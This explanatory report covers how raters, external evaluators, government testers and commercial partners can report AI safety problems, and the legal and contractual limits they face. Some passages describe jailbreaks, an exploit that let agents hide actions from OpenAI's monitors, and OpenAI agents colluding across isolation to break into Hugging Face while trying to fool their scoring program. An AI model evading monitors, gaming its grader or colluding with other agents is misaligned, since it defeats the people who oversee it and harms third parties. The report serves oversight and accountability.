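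Outsiders have successfully reported problems with AI models to the companies that make them. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT would leak personal details and other training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published their findings in late November.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities. It also lists bounties on the platform HackerOne, some of them for getting past the company's classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Users can report safety problems and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to an email address given on the page. A rater could use that address without being an employee, a contractor or a security expert.

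Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers who use the security form to comply with all applicable laws and not to live in a country under US sanctions. In return, Anthropic promises to evaluate their findings promptly.

A rater's contract with the vendor may be a bigger obstacle. A developer can promise not to sue her, but it can't easily stop the vendor from closing her account for breaking its confidentiality rules. She would be safer if she could reproduce the fault at home in the public chatbot and report it as an ordinary user. She can't do this if the model is unreleased, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

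The safe harbor that Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 would have protected people who test public models from lawsuits and account bans. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group turned to what should happen to the findings. They proposed:

- a standard report form, with details such as the system's version and how to reproduce the flaw, and rules of conduct for researchers;
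- disclosure programs at each developer that accept a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and include a safe harbor;
- a shared center to pass reports on to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Developers have moved furthest on the second proposal. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded most model-safety problems, saying they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. Bounties for finding flaws in safeguards have since become more common. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise some protection to outside evaluators. Each company still decides what counts as a flaw in its own program.

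These channels all work best for faults that someone else can reproduce, such as Labenz's finding that simple prompts got around GPT-4's refusals. A bug report could not have covered his other worry, that OpenAI had no adequate plan for controlling its next models, or a rater's report that she was instructed to mark every answer as safe. A developer can't reproduce a misleading evaluation by typing in a prompt, or patch a decision to release a model too early.

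Anyone can report a jailbreak without permission, but people with concerns about how an AI company behaves need a channel that accepts such complaints, like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It therefore matters a great deal whether outsiders can use those channels.

### How the institute grades the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, in five categories that range from reporting channels to protections specific to AI. The institute took its criteria from the EU directive, the ISO 37002 standard and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and added its own items on AI. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 points wherever it had no information.

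| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| People protected | 9 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy easy to find | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Reports of deceiving evaluators or regulators | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The overall score depends little on whether a company protects outsiders. It appears to be the average of the five category averages, and the range of people protected is one of eight items in its category. A company that protected only its current employees would therefore lose at most a quarter of a point (10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5). xAI's 0 for this item may mean only that the institute found no information.

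Some of the scores are also open to dispute. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes it. With 10 points for this item, OpenAI would have scored about 5.6 overall, level with Google. It got full marks for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, but the deadlines in its policy apply to misconduct, not safety concerns.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave Google 1.54 and OpenAI, the highest-scoring company, 3.56. Even the ISO 37002 standard scored only 8.35. By November the institute had raised Google to 4.9, but Google's score for making the policy easy to find was still 2. The overall score probably rose because Google told the institute more about its policy, which is of little use to a data annotator who still can't read it.

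A separate panel of seven experts grades the companies' governance, considering both their policies and their conduct. It gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The institute says Meta undermines a reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director who wrote a critical memoir, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches her agreement.

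All nine developers scored 0 for measuring how well their channels work, for example by tracking outcomes and cases of retaliation. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. Raters, who may not know which company's policy to look for, are unlikely to know more.

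## What can an evaluator or government tester do after judging a model unsafe?

An external evaluator who judges a model unsafe can tell the developer and often the public, but can't stop its release. The British and American government testers can't either. The European Commission comes closest to having that power. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, and to fine a developer that refuses.

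Short of stopping a release, a tester can take the matter higher up in the company, publish her findings, point out what the developer made her leave out, decline to give a verdict, or go to an authority. Her access agreement largely determines which of these she can do without breaching a contract.

### Reports that only the developer reads

The developer is usually the first to hear of a problem and sometimes the only one. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several new weaknesses. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report but showed only some of its own staff a redacted version (METR, 2026). Most of the tester's colleagues could not have judged how serious the weaknesses were until METR published more detail in May.

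METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary two months later. The nonprofits had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

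Publishing an unpatched exploit would tell attackers, and possibly the agents themselves, how to escape monitoring, which is a good reason to keep it private. That reason is much weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. It also doesn't explain why the evaluators could not at least say where they had removed something.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on secure hardware that hid AVERI's prompts from Google and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings confidentially and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that an evaluator and a developer could test a model without revealing their secrets to each other, but it was not designed to warn the public if the result was bad.

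If the staff who receive a report do nothing, an evaluator could contact the developer's board, as Nathan Labenz did with GPT-4 before OpenAI removed him from its red team. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, calls on developers to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have promised this.

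### Publishing, abstaining and going to an authority

Evaluators can disagree with a developer in public, as METR has done. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such work. It published its original review alongside one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

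METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that the same model would commit sabotage, and publicly assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. This is more useful to readers than only being told that something is missing, although they still have to trust METR's judgment.

METR has not always had this much freedom to publish. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Final approval lets an evaluator refuse a misleading edit that it might otherwise have to accept in order to publish at all.

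An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the models that this evaluation organization has tested, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained at the time that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo doubted that it could learn much from the model's behavior without many more experiments. An outsider who saw only the refusal might have mistaken it for a warning or missed it altogether, so an evaluator who wants a refusal to serve as a warning has to be free to explain it.

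Going to an authority is easier after the facts are public. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about AI agent incidents on 30 September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. By then, METR had published its account of the main incident. An evaluator with an unpublished finding must rely on the general rules that limit NDAs. In the United States, those rules mostly apply only to suspected breaches of law.

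For OpenAI, such a breach may be easier to identify. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general obtained safety and security commitments from the company when it restructured. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". An evaluator who saw OpenAI break a commitment would therefore know which office to write to. OpenAI could still end her access, and the proposed federal whistleblower bill would not prevent that.

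### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of evaluators' work after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents were mainly looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

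The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They got this access by recording what they couldn't establish, and OpenAI may have preferred to fix those gaps before publication.

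OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its internal investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had responded properly. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

METR had called for more than this in a proposal for investigating such incidents, published shortly before the first visit. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. The scope OpenAI set did not include training incidents.

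METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public report, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top of the public report that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

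In a footnote, the researchers write that they were "consciously aware" that their work might lead developers not to invite outsiders after future incidents. This awareness affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They add that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

There is no evidence that OpenAI threatened the evaluators or changed a finding. Their concern was partly for the public, which would learn less if the next company kept its incident to itself. But readers can't tell which judgment calls went in OpenAI's favor. Evaluators will have the same concern in every later investigation, and it will give them the most reason to soften their reports after the worst incidents, when a developer has the most to lose by inviting them in. Laws against retaliation can't do much about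 this, because evaluators soften their reports before the developer has done anything to them.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". However, in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October.

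The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, which would have made it harder for staff to speak openly to an evaluator. They also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would have made it harder for evaluators to compare companies. Reuters saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

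Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

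These replies only partly contradict the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match its two earlier arrangements with METR. In June, OpenAI had to approve the whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the summer pilot, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI may have changed its position by October, and one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's had already begun to change by 8 October.

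### What METR can publish about Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms for its six embedded evaluators from METR. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the categories include the customer data, legally privileged information and architecture details that are off limits to METR anyway.

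Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A worried employee could therefore talk to an outsider who already understands the systems. METR is not known to have a duty to act on what an employee tells it, so this isn't a full reporting channel.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. At the second level, evaluators learn more and can publish without approval. METR can also publish without approval, and it has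 much wider access.

Someone at SecureBio who found a serious danger could therefore tell Anthropic but might not be able to tell anyone else. The arrangement also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides after the review whether to promote them. Anthropic's justification is that it needs time to build a working relationship with an evaluator, which is reasonable for trade secrets but less convincing for a finding that the company has underestimated a biological risk.

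METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was an early test of the new terms. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence Anthropic redacted included an analysis of what might slow progress.

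Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing an alarming conclusion or from saying that important evidence was missing. Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An evaluator under the first-tier terms would have needed permission to publish such a finding.

METR can object to a redaction, but readers still can't see the removed findings. They therefore can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion from them, or whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them. It is also not obvious how an analysis of bottlenecks in research would count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, though the reported list of categories may be incomplete.

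### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements that gave Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire much less access than that.

Apollo's terms are described in the most detail. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. In thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo explains that OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

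Apollo faces a stricter rule on what it learns from conversations. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record showing whether the test was run, Apollo can't report what she said. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

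OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee outside the approved group therefore can't use Apollo to raise a concern in confidence.

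OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that they can get official statements, through a set process, about what they have learned informally. That process protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it also lets the company learn what its staff have been saying.

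| Arrangement | Access | Who decides what to publish | Response to redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve | No stated right to challenge |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to that of an employee | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Can challenge them publicly |
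| OpenAI (Apollo) | Selected models, data and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on conversations | Can explain their effect on its conclusions |

The other three agreements are also limited. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

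thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor might still stumble on a breach, but it would be outside the agreed questions, and it is unclear what she could then publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what employees discuss among themselves.

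OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees who had worked closely with outside evaluators, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. It isn't publicly established whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor, even if they are on the approved list.

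### The Forum's conditions and the critics of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It contains five minimum conditions:

- evaluators are independent of the developers, keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with them;
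- each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and they can disclose their disagreements;
- evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, speak to the board, and publish after a time-limited redaction process;
- developers don't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that continues if they report some;
- evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

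METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting most of these conditions, but Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, does not meet the one on commercial ties. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A damaging finding by Accenture's evaluators would put that joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

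The demand for protection from retaliation goes beyond what whistleblower laws usually offer. It would protect the organization as well as its staff, including against lawsuits and loss of funding. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have accepted it. METR depends less on developers for money because it has donors, but donors can't give it access to an unreleased model.

The Forum offers a more detailed model for such terms in its standard AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist. METR used the standard for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

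The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to write such rules. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a foundation tied to oil companies paid the inspectors of BP and Shell. He concedes that individuals may have sold their shares or changed their minds, but thinks the structure itself gives the public reason for distrust.

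People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he then criticized in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He notes that a question on its checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. It therefore misses people who left recently or are about to join. Scientific journals normally ask about the past few years, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

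His best example is METR's November report on Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was correct, and METR itself disclosed the talks in its disclosures for the report, but the question doesn't cover this obvious conflict. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a personal reason to avoid a harsh verdict, and because her access is confidential, readers can't easily tell if she has avoided one.

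He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's equity stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

Tighter rules could solve the problems with job offers and competitors. Bak-Coleman's more fundamental objection is that AEF-1 cannot address the influence of future access, and the footnote in the Hugging Face report supports him. Its three authors worried about how OpenAI would react, and that worry did not depend on job offers or shares in the company. His argument about donors is harder to assess, because he shows that the connections exist but not that they have changed a finding. METR's conclusions about Anthropic in November do not suggest that it was trying to please the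 industry.

### What British and American government testers can do

METR is at Anthropic by invitation, as are government testers. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors differ in an important way because they work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within a government department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator or has the legal power to delay a release. Both have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, 2025). In October 2025, formal authorization for CAISI was still a proposal for Congress, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

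An evaluator or government tester can tell the developer and the rest of the government. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. It first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites.

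OpenAI presents this as a success, and it was, because the company wanted to find such flaws. If a developer disputed a finding and released the model anyway, CAISI would have to rely on persuasion. That might be enough, since few companies would want to explain later why they had ignored a government warning. A minister or senior official could also apply pressure that the testers can't. But a developer could respond by giving the testers less access to its next model.

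Testers can publish more easily if they don't need the developer's help. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a model is unreleased, its developer may control much of what the public learns about it. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic included outside testing in its own system card for the model.

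Government testers have clearer legal protection than most evaluators if they disagree with their agency. British whistleblower law covers civil servants, so a tester could report a dangerous model within her department. The law doesn't protect a disclosure that is a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act, and it excludes employees of the intelligence agencies.

Most American federal employees have similar protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A CAISI tester who thought her managers had hidden a dangerous result could report it to the Commerce Department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. Going to a journalist would be much riskier, because the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime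 for government employees to reveal companies' confidential information without legal authority.

She might also have to show that the government did something wrong. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the 1989 law did not protect a tax official who had reported suspected fraud by a private company, because the law covers wrongdoing in government. The law would be more likely to protect her for reporting that CAISI ignored a danger than for reporting that a developer created one.

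### State proposals for auditors

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would give private AI auditors a more formal role by requiring them to register with a state agency. It would also let people report auditors' misconduct. These measures mainly protect against bad auditors, rather than protecting honest auditors whose clients might retaliate when they find a model dangerous.

California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have given auditors more influence. The state's attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defense against some injury lawsuits. An organization could have made releasing a dangerous model legally riskier by refusing or withdrawing its certificate, but it could not have prevented the release, because certification was voluntary. It might also have hesitated to refuse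 a certificate if developers could switch to a more lenient certifier.

Whatever SB 315 requires of developers, Illinois's general whistleblower law may not protect an auditing firm's employee, because the danger comes from the client's activities and not her employer's.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test general-purpose models, including their source code, without the developer's consent, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. These experts have access backed by law, and they can deliver a damaging report without fearing that the developer will end their contract, since the developer isn't a party to it.

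If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face the same fines as for breaking its other duties under the Act. A panel of scientific experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of AI developers, so an evaluator with close ties to one probably couldn't serve on it.

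These powers don't let the Commission stop a model before its release. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before launch. Suppose an embedded evaluator in California finds that a model due for release in ten days can help people make a biological weapon. She can warn the AI Office, which could ask the developer for documents and threaten to act as soon as the model reaches the EU market. But during those ten days, only the developer can decide to hold the model back.

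## What do cloud and commercial partners see, and whom can they tell?

A commercial partner may see a model months before its release, and unlike most evaluators, it can refuse to sell a model it considers unsafe. But its managers make that decision, and a contract with the developer usually limits what they can say publicly. An employee who thinks they are wrong can report her concern to someone more senior or to an authority. US law generally protects her only if she suspects that someone has broken the law.

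### What reaches a partner

A company that only rents out chips can tell how much computing power a developer is using and roughly when a large training run begins, but it may not be able to read anything the model writes. A company that resells the model or builds a product on it sees much more, including early versions, the planned release date and, after the launch, usage logs and complaints. If it also takes part in safety reviews, it knows which checks the developer agreed to and can notice when one is skipped.

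Some resellers run their own tests. TechStory reports that Microsoft's security teams red-teamed xAI's Grok 4 throughout July 2025, before a possible launch on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that the early findings were serious. The report is thinly sourced, but Microsoft had reason to be careful, since Grok had just posted pro-Hitler statements on X. Delaying a launch on Azure protects Azure's customers, but it doesn't warn people who use the same model elsewhere.

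A partner that gets only the finished product can miss dangerous behavior. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. A business using the production version would probably never see that behavior, even if it read its logs carefully.

### The company's decision and the employee's

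A partner company that finds a fault can ask the developer to fix it, or it can withhold its own product. Going public is harder because technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent, as The Indian Express notes. Whistleblower laws offer the partner little help, since they mostly protect individuals. If the developer cuts off access in response to a warning, the partner usually has to rely on its contract's termination terms.

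California protects a partner's employee, like a vendor's employee, from dismissal by her own employer if she reports a developer's breach of law to the state. The developer can't dismiss her, but it can complain to her employer, which may not want to lose a large customer. She may also be accusing her employer, if it knew about the fault and kept selling the model.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in its response to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in other products. They had set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

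In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance division that April, told The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the safety board (Roose, 2024). In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and that it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

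Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. An early version of the article in the NZ Herald includes his denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight", a limited trial that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. OpenAI's statement to Roose defended its safety record in general terms and did not mention India.

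Microsoft therefore confirmed the test and the missing approval, but not Kokotajlo's claim that the board ignored reports of strange behavior. He had worked for OpenAI, not Microsoft, and learned of the problem secondhand. The Microsoft staff who ran the trial knew about it directly, but none of them is known to have reported it. Kokotajlo could speak more freely than most former employees because he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, at the risk of losing equity he valued at about $1.7 million.

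OpenAI's directors apparently knew less than Microsoft did. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell them about the test. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft's representatives on the joint board presumably knew this, so they could have corrected Altman if they had known what he told the directors.

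According to Microsoft, the joint review already existed when OpenAI's staff declined to tell Nathan Labenz about any conditions for releasing GPT-4. If he had known about the review, he could have asked whether GPT-4 had passed.

A Microsoft employee who objected to the trial would have had little legal protection. Microsoft wrote that it had set up the review well before any regulation required one, so skipping it broke an agreement between two companies but not necessarily a law. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises a joint review and the developer releases a model without it, a partner's employee in California can report a breach of law. She can't report on that basis if the promise appears only in a private contract.

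### Shane Jones and the image generators

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft. His job involved AI products for its retail customers, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024). In his free time he tested Copilot Designer, an image generator Microsoft had built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that he found it easy to make sexualized images of women and pictures of teenagers with guns.

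He first tried to warn people about DALL-E 3 itself, in a December 2023 open letter on LinkedIn that asked OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he did. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* also reports his allegation that the company's lawyers blocked his attempts to alert the public. OpenAI said it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

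In March 2024 Jones wrote to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and to Microsoft's board. He was particularly worried that Copilot Designer could add harmful content to images made from harmless prompts. For example, "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman. He told Khan that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused.

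Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones, according to Fortune (2024). Jones said he had already spent three months trying to get the company to address his concerns. Within days of his letter to the FTC, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts described in the CNBC report that broke the story.

Jones worked for Microsoft, which sold Copilot Designer, but was an outsider to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model, DALL-E 3. Only Microsoft could dismiss him or withdraw the product. Microsoft could also add filters to the product, but OpenAI had to fix any fault in the model itself. Jones therefore had to pursue two companies over what looked to a user like one problem.

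Jones's legal protection depended on his relationship with Microsoft. No general federal law protected him just for warning that a product was unsafe. Anyone can write to the FTC, but doing so doesn't in itself protect an employee from dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to Microsoft as a listed company, but he was complaining about harm to users, not fraud against shareholders.

State law may have given Jones more protection. He appears to have worked in Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters. The state's courts allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy, which can include a dismissal for whistleblowing. Jones would have had to identify such a policy. Consumer protection was the obvious candidate, since he wanted Microsoft to add disclosures to the product and the FTC enforces the law against deceptive practices. He is not known to have been dismissed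 after sending his letters.

The order to remove the LinkedIn letter is harder to assess. Microsoft may have worried that the letter would lead people to a way around the safeguards. But Jones had tested public products, and an ordinary customer could have posted a similar letter without asking Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft therefore had a weaker claim to secrecy than if he had revealed an unreleased model.

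### Companies that discover an incident, or have a part in it

A company can discover that a model is misbehaving without knowing whose model it is. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure without human direction. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were using. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions, so it was looking for an outside attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in during a test.

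Hugging Face didn't know who the developer was, so it could not have reported the problem to them privately. It told law enforcement and the public, brought in outside forensic specialists and promised to contact anyone affected. It also gave an address where anyone could report a security concern.

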